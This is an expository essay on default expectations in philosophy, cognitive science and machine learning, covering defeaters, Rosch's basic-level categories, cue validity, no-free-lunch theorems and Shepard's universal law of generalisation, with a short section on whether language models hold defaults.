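# Default expectations: why minds and learned systems rely on them, and where they fail

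## What a default expectation is

A default expectation is a prediction about a thing, based on its kind or on a familiar cue, that holds unless there is evidence against it. For example, someone who sits on an unfamiliar kitchen chair in a friend's new flat without inspecting it first expects it to hold her because it is a chair. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have all written about these expectations, partly because people could hardly manage daily life without them and partly because they sometimes fail badly.

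The episode has several steps. The visitor sees a level surface at about knee height, with four legs under it and a back rising behind. That shape is the cue, an observable feature that triggers a default expectation. From the cue, she assigns the object to a kind, chairs. Chairs hold people, so she predicts that this one will hold her, and she acts on the prediction by putting her weight on the seat. She remains ready to abandon the prediction throughout, and stops halfway down if the seat tilts under her hand or her friend calls out "not that one".

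The visitor need not think any of this. Ludwig Wittgenstein used almost the same example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). When he sat down, he of course believed the chair would bear him, but he "had no thought of its possibly collapsing". Two remarks later he pointed out that "I am expecting him" can simply mean that the speaker would be surprised if the man didn't come. By the same test, the visitor expected the chair to hold if a collapse would have surprised her, whatever she was thinking at the time.

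Knowing what kind of thing something is usually lets a person predict many things about it. *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (Minsky, 1974), an early attempt to describe common sense in a form that a computer could use, proposed that people store a "frame" for each familiar sort of thing or situation. Each frame has slots already filled with default values. For a chair, these would include four legs resting on the floor, a level seat and an upright back. Minsky attached the defaults only loosely, so that facts about the actual chair could easily replace them. People can also form expectations without first deciding what kind of thing they are dealing with. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, a person may be unsure whether a fruit is an apple and still judge it close enough to an apple to be edible.

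### Exceptions, defeaters and shortcuts

An exception is a case that falls under a default but lacks the expected property, such as a kitchen chair that collapses. A defeater is information that gives someone reason to withdraw the expectation. The two often occur together, but an exception is a fact about the chair, while a defeater is something a person has learned. If a crack is hidden inside a chair leg, the chair is an exception, but the visitor has no defeater. She does have one if she sees a "do not sit" note on a chair, even if the chair is sound.

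According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock divided defeaters into two sorts. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion. For example, the visitor sees that someone has sawn halfway through a leg of the chair. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the usual connection holds in this case, without being evidence for the opposite conclusion. If the visitor learns that her friend builds fake furniture for films, she no longer knows whether she can rely on how the chair looks, though this one may be fine. Overriding a default means setting it aside because of the facts of the case.

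The alternative to relying on the default is case-by-case analysis, which means working out what is true of this particular chair from its own details. The visitor could turn it over, test every joint and lower herself slowly, but this usually takes more time than it is worth. Even then she would be relying on other defaults, such as that wood which looks sound is sound inside and that the floor will hold. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met this difficulty in the 1960s when they tried to formalise how a program could reason about actions, and they named it the qualification problem. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with an action, so the program has to presume that the action will succeed once a short list of conditions is met.

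"If it looks like a chair, sit on it" is a heuristic, a simple procedure that uses only part of the available information and is usually good enough. *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics in much this way and adds that how well one works is an empirical question. The default expectation is the prediction the heuristic relies on, in this case that a chair can be sat on. The reason for having either is cognitive economy, which means getting as much useful prediction as possible for the effort, time and memory used. Economy also affects which category a person uses. "Furniture" includes bookshelves, so it predicts little about sitting, while "beech ladder-back with a rush seat" predicts slightly more than "chair" but takes longer to recognise. Psychologists call the middle level, here "chair", the basic level, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive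 Science describes it as a compromise between informativeness and effort.

### Expectations as unstated premises

The visitor's reasoning, "This is a chair, therefore it will hold me," is not a valid argument because it is missing a premise. Gärdenfors (1993), in *The Role of Expectations in Reasoning*, proposed that people fill such gaps with their expectations. They use an expectation as they would any other premise, except that they give it up when it conflicts with a stated fact. They leave it unsaid because the listener normally shares it.

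The recipe that follows from this is short. Take what is known, add as many expectations as are compatible with it, and draw whatever follows by ordinary logic. Gärdenfors's own example is a conference speaker. The audience expects him to be on his feet and, less firmly, not to be red in the face. Suppose they learn that he is giving the talk standing on his hands. The expectation about his feet is gone, and the one about his face goes with it, because they also expect people who stand on their hands to turn red. So one withdrawal doesn't leave the audience with nothing to go on; a more specific expectation takes over. (Which expectation gives way first is a matter for formal rules, and logicians disagree about some of them.)

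Gärdenfors also found evidence of these hidden premises in the word "but", which he thinks is acceptable when the first half of a sentence leads one to expect the opposite of the second. People expect chairs to hold them, so "It's a chair, but it won't hold you" sounds natural, whereas "It's a chair, but it will hold you" would make a listener suspect that other chairs in the house might not.

A defeater overrides an expectation only if the person believes it, as one of Gärdenfors's cases illustrates. The psychologist Alexander Luria told an illiterate Central Asian villager, Nazir-Said, that there are no camels in Germany and that the city of B. is in Germany, then asked whether B. had camels. Nazir-Said replied that it probably did, since a large city ought to have some. Luria took answers like this as evidence that illiterate people reason poorly, but Gärdenfors thought such villagers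 would not use a stranger's statement as a premise when they had no experience of the matter themselves. The transcripts support him fairly well. Another interviewee, asked about bears in the far north, said that his people speak only of what they see. On that reading, Nazir-Said kept his expectation about large cities because he had not accepted that Germany has no camels.

### Laws, probabilities, habits and biases

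The default expectation that chairs hold people belongs with the generalisations that Aristotle said hold "for the most part". One collapsed chair doesn't refute it, though it would refute the universal law that every chair holds every person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writing the exceptions into the law (unless the chair is cracked, or rotten, or made of paper) fails because the list would be hopelessly long and because nobody has met or imagined some of the exceptions yet.

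A default also differs from a probability estimate in that it has no number attached. The visitor doesn't need to know whether her confidence in the chair is 99% or 99.99%. On Gärdenfors's analysis, "chairs normally hold people" means only that, given that something is a chair, its failing to hold a person is less expected than its holding one. This ranking behaves differently from a probability when claims are combined. In his system, two claims together are exactly as expected as the less expected of the two. Suppose a hall has 100 chairs, each with an independent 0.99 chance of holding its guest. The probability that all of them hold is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. In the ranking, if each chair is equally expected to hold, then "all hundred will hold" is as expected as "this one will hold". Gärdenfors admits that this condition is the most questionable of the three he puts on the ranking.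 The hall example suggests why, since a caterer who would trust any one of the chairs should still bring a few spares.

Habits are harder to separate from defaults, since sitting down is itself habitual. But a habit is a repeated action that a familiar situation triggers, and it may involve no prediction. A man who drums his fingers on the table, for example, expects nothing from it. New information can also end an expectation without ending the habit. If someone learns that her usual chair broke last night, she immediately stops expecting it to hold her, but she may still walk halfway across the room towards it out of habit.

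A bias is a systematic error. Every default is biased in a weak sense, because a person who always expects chairs to hold can be wrong only when one collapses. The word usually means something stronger, such as continuing to trust a batch of chairs after half of them have broken. Even a bias in this stronger sense is not always a handicap. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) argues that a biased mind that ignores some information can handle uncertainty better than an unbiased one that tries to use all of it.

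### Three hard cases

An actor walks onto an unfamiliar stage set and sees a chair, which may be ordinary or may be balsa wood, built to shatter in the fight scene. The balsa chair is an exception if anything with the right shape counts as a chair, but not a chair at all if chairs must be built for sitting on. The definition of a default expectation covers both cases, because it allows a prediction from a familiar cue as well as from a kind, and the cue misled him either way. In Minsky's account, people explain such misfits, including toy chairs and chairs too delicate to sit on, by a context of play or art, which lets them keep their general idea of a chair. Here the stage is an undercutting defeater. In a parallel case in *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a psychological experiment, then adds that it is a scene in a play and remarks that now everything is different.

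The second case is a man who takes a pistol out of a drawer, assumes it is empty as it has always been, and points it at a friend as a joke. It is loaded. His assumption fits the definition as well as the visitor's does, because he made a prediction from familiar cues and noticed no evidence against it. An expectation can therefore be a default expectation whether or not it is safe to act on. The case also separates two steps that the chair example combines, the prediction and the action. A careful owner can follow the usual rule of treating every gun as loaded while fully expecting the gun in her hand to be empty. She keeps the expectation but doesn't act on it.

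Default expectations can also be stereotypes about people. One of Gärdenfors's examples is that someone who hears that a person is a Spanish woman will anticipate that she is dark and temperamental. The example has aged badly, but it fits the definition of a default expectation and has the same form as the chair example. However, manufacturers design chairs to hold people, and people are not designed to match descriptions of their group. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that general statements such as "Boys are good at math" can lead people to treat a social group like a natural kind, as if its members shared an unchangeable essence. Unlike a chair, a person can be wronged by a prediction. She can also answer questions, so case-by-case analysis may require only asking her.

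### Defaults in a language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. These probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the model, developers run it over enormous quantities of text. At each point, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the word that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. After enough training, the model should give "opened her book" a higher probability than "turned into a swan" as a continuation of "she sat down on the chair and". Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm are correct, such as solutions to sums.

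When a user asks a question, the weights normally stay fixed. The program picks a next word, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. In extended thinking, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Each new word depends on the text so far, so a detail the model wrote while reasoning ("the chair is cardboard") can change which answer is probable.

A system's training distribution is the range of examples developers fitted it to, along with how often each kind occurs. For a language model, these are frequencies in writing, which can be very different from frequencies in the world. For example, people rarely write that a chair held their weight, though chairs almost always do.

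More than thirty years ago, Gärdenfors described the weights of a trained network as an implicit representation of the network's "expectations", putting the word in quotation marks. Whether networks literally have expectations is still disputed. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that even if a model's internal states represent the world, they may not be beliefs, since not every state that represents something is a belief in humans either. This is a difficulty for the simple argument that models reliably answer that Paris is the capital of France, so they know it, and so they believe it. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute over whether models have human-like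 capacities or only match shallow patterns to old disagreements about what language and cognition are.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says a system has a "quasi-belief" if its behaviour can be interpreted as though it had the belief, which leaves open whether the belief is real. A default can be understood in the same way. A language model has the default that chairs hold people if its answers treat a chair as able to hold someone when the text mentions nothing unusual, and if those answers tend to change when the text gives a reason to think otherwise (a defeater). An experimenter can test this with pairs of questions, one about a man sitting down on a kitchen chair and one which adds that the chair is a papier-mâché prop. If both answers are the same, the model may have a default that it failed to override this once, or it may have only a fixed association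 between chairs and sitting that no added fact would change. It takes many pairs to tell which.

Decent evidence supports the first half of that condition. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites studies in which language models rated a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and generalised more readily from robins than from penguins, much as people do. These results concern what a model predicts about a thing from its kind, not how readily it gives up that prediction.

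## Why objects of the same kind are predictable

The visitor can predict that an unfamiliar chair will hold her only because the features of chairs occur together. An object shaped like a chair is usually also strong enough to hold a person. If seats, legs and strength were distributed among objects at random, she could not use an object's shape to judge whether to sit on it.

In *Principles of Categorization*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch explained human categories with two principles. The first is cognitive economy, which means that people try to get the most information for the least effort. Finer distinctions allow more predictions, but a person gains nothing from a distinction that makes no difference to her purposes. The second is that the world, as people perceive it, has structure. Wings occur with feathers more often than with fur, and things that look like chairs are more likely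 to be good for sitting on than things that look like cats.

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that some attributes occur together more often than others. They were responding to some anthropologists' view that a child's surroundings are a continuum, which adults teach the child to divide with words. That view would be reasonable, they argued, only if every attribute combined equally often with every other.

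### Cue validity

The cue validity of a feature for a kind is the probability that a thing with that feature belongs to the kind. The prevalence of a feature is the share of a kind's members that have it. Suppose a naturalist counts 200 animals on an island: 80 birds, of which 8 are penguins, and 120 mammals, of which 20 are bats.

| Feature | Birds (of 80) | Mammals (of 120) | Cue validity for "bird" | Prevalence among birds |
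|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 80 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wings | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Flies | 72 | 20 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Fur | 0 | 120 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For wings, the calculation is $80/(80+20) = 0.8$. This measure goes from feature to kind, while the other goes from kind to feature, and a default expectation based on a kind uses both. The naturalist sees wings, concludes that the animal is a bird (right 80% of the time), and predicts that it flies because 90% of birds do. She will sometimes mistake a bat for a bird, but her prediction that it flies will still be correct.

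The island has structure in the sense that wings and feathers tend to occur together. Of the 100 winged animals, 80 have feathers, and none of the 100 wingless ones do. With the same totals but no structure, 40 animals in each group would have feathers, so seeing a wing would not help her predict feathers. These numbers depend on which animals live on the island. If it had 1,000 bats instead of 20, the cue validity of wings for "bird" would fall to about 0.07.

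### Why "chair" and not "furniture"

Rosch's two principles together explain why people favour the basic level. A narrower category such as "kitchen chair" adds little to "chair", because nearly everything it predicts is equally true of living-room chairs. Rosch and colleagues put this in terms of cue validity, proposing that the sum of the cue validities of a category's attributes is highest at the basic level.

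They then tested the idea in four ways. In the first experiment, 200 students had a minute and a half per word to list the attributes of things such as furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs. The researchers kept attributes that at least six of the 20 students given a word had mentioned, and seven judges corrected the lists. "Furniture" ended up with no attributes at all. Chairs, tables and lamps averaged 7, and narrower types such as desk lamps 7.8. The list for "chair" included legs, a seat, a back and "holds people", which is the visitor's default expectation. "Kitchen chair" added nothing to it. (The pattern was less tidy for vehicles, where narrower types such as sports cars gained about five attributes over cars, buses and trucks.)

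In the second experiment, students described, muscle by muscle, the movements they would make when using each object. They agreed on only one movement for furniture in general, looking at it, but on an average of about 12 for basic-level pieces such as chairs. The movements for a chair included turning round, bending the knees and letting go of one's weight. Kitchen and living-room chairs called for almost the same sequence. Another class watched volunteers sit down, eat grapes, put on a sock and hammer a nail, and the class's descriptions largely matched the imagined ones.

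Both experiments relied on what people put into words, so the next two used shapes. The researchers traced outlines from randomly chosen pictures, adjusted them to the same size and orientation, and laid one over another. In 15 of 16 basic-level categories, the outlines of two members overlapped more than those of a member and something else from the same broad category. For example, two cars overlapped more than a car and a motorcycle. Overlap increased again within narrower categories, but by much less.

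Finally, they drew outlines midway between two shapes and asked students what each one was. When both shapes came from the same basic-level category, students named the object correctly for 25 of 32 drawings on average. When the shapes came from different basic-level categories, such as a chair and a table, students picked the right broad category for only 11 of 32, and they did no better than chance once the researchers excluded drawings in which a student could still make out one of the original objects. People can therefore recognise an average chair, but furniture as a whole has no average shape that they can recognise.

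Rosch and colleagues had expected the basic level for living things to be oak, trout or sparrow, based on the anthropologist Brent Berlin's work on plant names, but it turned out to be tree, fish and bird. Students credited birds in general with 14 attributes and cardinals, eagles and sparrows with only 16 on average. The researchers' explanation was that their city-dwelling students didn't know the attributes that distinguish one kind of tree or fish from another. In a later check, students confused oaks with maples and made mistakes with all the fish, but they told the three birds apart perfectly. For birds, the explanation therefore has to be that students knew the names and looks but little else.

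One participant's answers support the idea that knowledge shifts the basic level. He had been an aircraft mechanic, and he gave long lists of attributes for different types of airplane, while other students gave one short list for "airplane". He also worked on the engines of each type differently and pictured airplanes from underneath. He is only one person, but the visitor's friend who builds fake furniture probably also sees something more specific than "a chair".

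### Measuring a category's usefulness

Cue validity on its own cannot explain the basic level. *Explaining Basic Categories* (Corter and Gluck, 1992) recounts Gregory Murphy's point that cue validity always favours the broadest category. Every bird is an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird. Adding up cue validities over shared attributes avoids this problem only because members of broad categories share few attributes. Douglas Medin noted that prevalence has the opposite fault. It tends to favour the narrowest category, since a robin is more likely to fly than a bird in general.

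Corter and Gluck's alternative was to ask how much better a person can guess a thing's features once she knows its category. They assumed that people guess a feature as often as it occurs. Someone who knows nothing about a thing then guesses that it has feature $f$ with probability $P(f)$, and it does have it with probability $P(f)$, so she correctly guesses its presence with probability $P(f)^2$. If she knows that the thing belongs to category $c$, this becomes $P(f \mid c)^2$. Adding up the improvement over all features, and multiplying by how often the category comes up, gives its "category utility":

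$$CU(c) = P(c)\sum_{f}\left[P(f \mid c)^2 - P(f)^2\right]$$

Their example is tabloid newspapers. Suppose a third of newspapers are tabloids, and 90% of tabloids have a picture on the front page, compared with 60% of all newspapers. All newspapers use black ink. Ink contributes $1 - 1 = 0$, because knowing that a paper is a tabloid doesn't help anyone guess its ink color. Pictures contribute $0.81 - 0.36 = 0.45$, so the utility of "tabloid" is about $0.33 \times 0.45 \approx 0.15$.

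Corter and Gluck applied the formula to lists of features for furniture, fruit and musical instruments, and it ranked the basic level highest in all nine cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they treated each broad category as the whole population. Learning that a piece of furniture is furniture then adds no information, so "furniture" automatically scored zero, and "chair" only had to outscore narrower types. When they added an invented rival category alongside each broad one, the basic level scored highest in only five of the nine cases, and "fruit" scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes". They suspected that the rival was unrealistically different, since it had no features in common with fruit. When they let it share two of fruit's features, "apple" and "peach" again scored higher than "fruit".

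The formula captures the trade-off between information and generality, but its result depends on what else is around, which seems right. Knowing that something is a chair is useful in a junk shop but not in a warehouse full of chairs. Rosch similarly argued that a man choosing a chair in a furniture shop will think in finer categories than "chair".

### Typical members

Some members of a kind are more predictable than others. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked 400 students to list attributes of 20 members of each of six broad categories, including furniture, vehicles and clothing. Hardly any attribute belonged to all 20 members of a category. Instead, as Wittgenstein had described, different members shared different attributes, just as two relatives may have the same nose and another two the same chin.

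To measure how widely a member's attributes were shared within its category, Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute a score equal to the number of members that had it, then added up the scores of each member's attributes. The totals closely matched other students' ratings of how good an example each member was, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. The five most typical vehicles (cars, trucks, buses, motorcycles and trains) had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical (horses, blimps, skates, wheelbarrows and elevators) had two. Totals and ratings also correlated within basic-level categories, where students judged pictures, though less strongly for some (0.81 for chairs and 0.69 for lamps).

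Such a correlation doesn't show that shared attributes make something seem typical, since people may instead notice the attributes of whatever they already think of as typical. Rosch and Mervis therefore also made up categories of letter strings and controlled how much the strings overlapped. People learned strings with more overlap more easily, identified them faster and rated them as better examples.

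Psychologists call the clearest members of a category its prototypes. Rosch called "a prototype" a "convenient grammatical fiction" because the term refers to people's judgments that some members are clearer cases than others, not to a single ideal chair stored in the head. These judgments don't show whether people store an average, a tally of features or a set of remembered examples.

For default expectations, what matters is that people seem to have typical members in mind when they think about a kind. The students in the 1976 experiments said that birds fly and chirp and that chairs are made of wood, and the judges let this stand, although penguins and plastic chairs are familiar enough. Rosch and colleagues concluded that people exaggerate the structure they find, turning "most" into "all". Rosch's example of a sentence about twenty or so birds perched on telephone wires shows the same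 habit. "Sparrows" fits in place of "birds", and "turkeys" is ridiculous. A prediction based on "bird" is therefore safer for a sparrow than for a turkey. (Typicality of this sort is not the whole story, since people also treat some uncommon properties as characteristic of a kind.)

### Do people put the structure there themselves?

Rosch raised a serious objection to her own account. She had at first thought that attributes were simply there in the world, but some of the attributes her students listed made her doubt it. Nobody could pick out the "seat" of a chair without already knowing what chairs are. A piano is "large" for furniture but tiny for a building. Describing a table with "you eat on it" presupposes knowledge about people and meals. If people define attributes with their categories in mind, it is no surprise that the attributes fit the categories.

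Rosch replied that the influence runs both ways. Over time, speakers of a language adjust their attributes to make their categories look neat, but if the system fits the world too poorly, it will tend to shift back. Even if the idea of a "wing" owes something to the idea of a bird, the things people call wings still occur with the things they call feathers. The facts are also relative to what a perceiver can sense, since a dog's categories would surely include smells that people cannot detect. Rosch admitted that this left her with no obvious unit to start from, and she turned to studying everyday events, such as making breakfast, in which objects serve as props.

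The reply is reasonable, and it is stronger with the shape experiments than with the attribute lists alone. People had sorted the pictures into chairs and tables, but that sorting did not guarantee that the outlines of chairs would overlap. A choice of words also seems unlikely to affect whether an object can hold a person who weighs 80 kilograms. The objection is a bigger problem for the counts of attributes, because they depend on what people find worth mentioning.

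### Why attributes cluster

Attributes often go together because one thing causes several of them. The structure of gold atoms, for example, accounts for the metal's colour, its density and its failure to rust. Birds have both wings and feathers because they inherited them from common ancestors, and the combination lasted partly because it is useful for flying. Chairs resemble one another because people make them for the same purpose. The seat has to be at a height that suits human legs, and the frame has to support a person's weight. Makers also copy designs that have worked, and customers return chairs that break.

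The philosopher Richard Boyd built a general account of kinds on this idea. On his view, many kinds are "homeostatic property clusters": groups of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism maintains them, somewhat as the body keeps its temperature steady. No single property has to be present in every member, so the account allows for exceptions, as default expectations do. Magnus, in *NK≠HPC*, cites a remark by Richard Samuels and Michael Ferreira that philosophers of science had come as close to a consensus on this view as they ever get, but he argues that the popular version differs from Boyd's.

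New chairs have legs and upright backs like the old ones because carpenters keep making them that way and customers keep buying them. If chairs are to count as a property cluster, we have to allow that the mechanism keeping their properties together lies outside the chairs. In one popular wording, which Magnus quotes from Hilary Kornblith, the properties themselves "work to maintain and reinforce each other". That may describe a living body, but a chair's legs do nothing to give later chairs upright backs.

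Another difficulty is that members of a kind can differ in stable ways. *Taxonomy, Polymorphism, and History* (2005) argues that an account built on similarities between individuals can't adequately explain such differences within a species, or the species' history. It proposes treating the distribution of traits across a population as basic. For example, someone who knows only that a bird is a peafowl can't say whether it has a long train. If she also knows how the trait is distributed between the sexes, she can say what to expect once she learns the bird's sex.

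Knowing why features usually occur together also helps a person predict when they won't. A balsa stage chair looks like an ordinary chair but isn't as sturdy, because its maker wanted it to break.

### Why no default works in every possible world

The mathematician David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that, averaged over all possible worlds, no way of learning from examples predicts new cases better than any other, a result known as a "no-free-lunch" theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain it with an oatmeal example in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2021). On each of three mornings, someone guesses whether her oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), going only by the mornings before. Suppose one rule is to expect the same as yesterday, another is to expect the opposite, and both start with a guess of T.

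| What happens | Correct guesses, "same as yesterday" | Correct guesses, "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 3 | 1 |
| TTN | 2 | 2 |
| TNT | 1 | 3 |
| TNN | 2 | 2 |
| NTT | 1 | 1 |
| NTN | 0 | 2 |
| NNT | 1 | 1 |
| NNN | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each rule is perfect in one history, completely wrong in one, and right once or twice in the other six. The same is true of all 128 possible rules for this game, including ones that ignore the past. Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing the learning method that does best on examples held back for testing. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, on this kind of average, choosing the method that does worst on those examples is just as good.

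The theorem's average gives all eight histories equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the cook tosses a fair coin each morning. Yesterday's bowl is then no help in predicting today's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this assumption is unmotivated and comes down to assuming that learning is impossible. It also matches the world without structure that Rosch and colleagues described, where every combination of attributes is equally common. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that all learners are equally good in the actual world.

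To predict new cases from data, a learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some possibilities over others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a statistician who tries to do without one by treating every possible pattern as equally probable. After she has seen some of the answers, the remaining patterns are still equally probable, and equal numbers of them give each possible answer for any case she hasn't seen. How well a learner does on new cases depends on how closely its bias fits the world it is in. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes this relation precise. Expecting the next chair to hold because earlier ones did is a bias of this kind. It works where people build chairs to hold people, and it would fail badly if chairs alternately held and collapsed.

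Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a general preference for simple patterns can succeed on every structured problem, meaning one whose data has a short description. If so, a learner doesn't need a specialised bias for each subject, as some people have concluded. Given enough mornings, a learner with this preference should come to expect good oatmeal every day in the house where it is always good, and every other day in the house where it alternates. In the house where the cook tosses a coin, it would do no better than any other learner.

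## How a few examples become a general expectation

A walker eats an unfamiliar red berry and is sick an hour later. She will avoid berries of exactly that red, but she also has to decide whether to avoid the darker ones on the next bush and the orange ones across the path. She could get sick again if she avoids too few kinds, or pass up safe fruit if she avoids too many. One bad berry isn't enough evidence to settle the question, so her decision depends partly on her assumptions about how much one kind of berry can vary, which are an example of an inductive bias.

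### Shepard's law

People and animals extend what they learn in a surprisingly regular way. Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, reported that the probability of carrying a response over from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them:

$$g(d) = e^{-d/k}$$

Here $d$ is the distance, and $k$ determines how quickly the curve falls. If $k = 1$, the probability is 37% at a distance of 1, 14% at 2 and 5% at 3, so each further step multiplies it by the same fraction.

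Psychological distance can be very different from physical distance. Violet and red light have wavelengths at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people generalise more readily between them than from either to green. To find the psychological distances, Shepard used multidimensional scaling, which takes data on how similar people find things, or how often they confuse them, and places the things on a map with similar ones close together. When Shepard applied it to people's judgments of 14 pure colours, the points fell almost on a circle. The curve relating similarity to distance was close to exponential for these colours, and so was the generalisation curve for pigeons that had learned to respond to a particular colour. The procedure didn't force this shape, because it assumes only that similarity decreases with distance.

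Shepard assumes that things come in kinds whose members share important consequences, such as being poisonous. Each kind occupies a region of the map. The walker knows that the poisonous region includes the berry she ate, but not how far it extends in either direction, so she can only estimate how likely it is to include the next berry.

Suppose berry colours lie along a line, and the poisonous kind covers an unbroken stretch of 10, 20 or 40 shades. After eating the berry, she considers the three widths equally likely, and the berry's shade could be anywhere in the stretch. The table gives the probability that another berry is also poisonous.

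| Shades away from the first berry | If the kind covers 10 | If it covers 20 | If it covers 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For any one width, the probability falls in a straight line until it reaches zero. The average falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because the narrow stretches drop out early. With a continuous range of widths $s$, which have probabilities $p(s)$ after the first berry, the average becomes

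$$g(d) = \int_d^\infty p(s)\left(1 - \frac{d}{s}\right)ds$$

Shepard found that any reasonable choice of $p(s)$ gives an approximately exponential curve, and that the choice that assumes least about width gives an exactly exponential one. In that case, a region of width $s$ starts out with probability proportional to $e^{-s/k}$, so wide regions are less probable than narrow ones. But a wide region is more likely to include any particular berry, so eating one multiplies each region's probability by its width. After normalization, this gives $p(s) = s\,e^{-s/k}/k^2$, and the integral is $e^{-d/k}$.

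Shepard's theory also covers how differences in more than one respect combine. Suppose a berry differs from the first by 3 units in colour and 4 in size. If kinds that vary widely in colour also tend to vary widely in size, the distance between the berries is roughly the straight line across the map, which is 5. If how widely a kind varies in colour is unrelated to how widely it varies in size, the differences add up to 7, like the distance walked along city blocks.

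Shepard also assumed, provisionally, that a kind's region is in one piece. One chair could gradually change into any other and still be recognisable as a chair at every step, but there may be no such path from a sofa to a floor lamp that passes only through furniture. The kinds that meet this condition are much the same as Rosch's basic-level categories. The assumption also has the advantage of allowing sharp boundaries, so an edible mushroom and a poisonous one can belong to different kinds even if they look nearly identical, and dogs can belong to the same kind even if they look very different.

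Most of the early evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli, such as colours and speech sounds. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, 120 of each. The researchers combined 214,200 existing judgments of similarity with 390,819 new judgments from 2,406 people, who answered questions such as how likely one animal was to have a certain enzyme if another had it. The enzyme was invented so that nobody could use specialist knowledge. An exponential curve fitted better than a straight line in all six comparisons. For the similarity of animals, it explained 85% of the variation, compared with 78% for the line. For the enzyme question about vegetables, the figures were only 20% and 18%, but those ratings were noisy, and two random halves of them correlated at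 just 0.19.

A quadratic curve fit almost as well as the exponential one, so these results support the bend in Shepard's curve more firmly than its exact formula. They also come only from people in the United States, but the law seems to extend beyond humans. According to *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, it held for what bees had learned about places, both for distance from a landmark and for direction to it. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (Chater and Vitányi, 2018) derives a version for things too complex to represent as points in a space. In this version, the distance between two things is the length of the shortest computer program that turns a description of one into a description of the other.

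### The same curve from limited capacity

Sims, in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derived an exponential curve without assuming anything about kinds. Sims treats perception as a communication channel that can carry only a limited amount of information, so it has to make some mistakes. The best such channel makes costly mistakes rarely and cheap ones more often. If mistaking one thing for another costs $L$ in either direction, and there is no cost for getting things right, the strength of generalisation between them in the best channel is

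$$G = e^{sL}$$

where $s$ is a negative number that depends on the channel's capacity. A channel with more capacity has a steeper curve. When the cost of a mistake is the psychological distance between the two things, this is Shepard's law. The same mathematics has also helped to explain the limits of visual working memory.

Sims applied the theory to published experiments on taste, loudness, colour and other senses, and the curves were almost perfectly exponential. But Sims had inferred the costs from the same mistakes that the curves describe, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A better test used an experiment from the 1950s in which people identified consonants at six levels of noise. Noise reduces the information a listener can take in, so the theory predicts how much the curve should flatten at each level, and the predictions were close. In one condition of another experiment,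 people identifying the loudness of tones lost more money for overestimating than for underestimating. The costs Sims inferred were lopsided in that condition and symmetrical when the penalties were equal. Shepard's distances are the same in both directions, so they don't predict this difference.

Sims also tested JPEG, the standard method of compressing photographs, which replaces some pixels with slightly different ones to save space. Its errors also followed an exponential curve. JPEG doesn't infer what kind of thing a pixel is, so it is hard to see how Shepard's derivation could explain this.

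However, Sims's account is about mistaking one thing for another, and the walker can see that the orange berry isn't the red one. Shepard insisted that generalisation is a decision that two obviously different things may be of the same kind, not a failure to tell them apart. The enzyme judgments fit this description, since the participants were comparing two photographs side by side. The visitor's expectations about her friend's chair fit it too, since she had no trouble distinguishing that chair from her own. Limited capacity may well explain the curve for faint sounds and similar colours, but default expectations need an explanation closer to Shepard's.

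### More examples, narrower expectations

Shepard derived his law for a learner with one example. The psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended it to several, using Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ after seeing examples $X$:

$$P(h \mid X) \propto P(X \mid h)\,P(h)$$

$P(h)$ is the prior probability of the hypothesis, before any examples, and $P(X \mid h)$ is the probability of the examples if the hypothesis were true. To decide about a new thing, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it.

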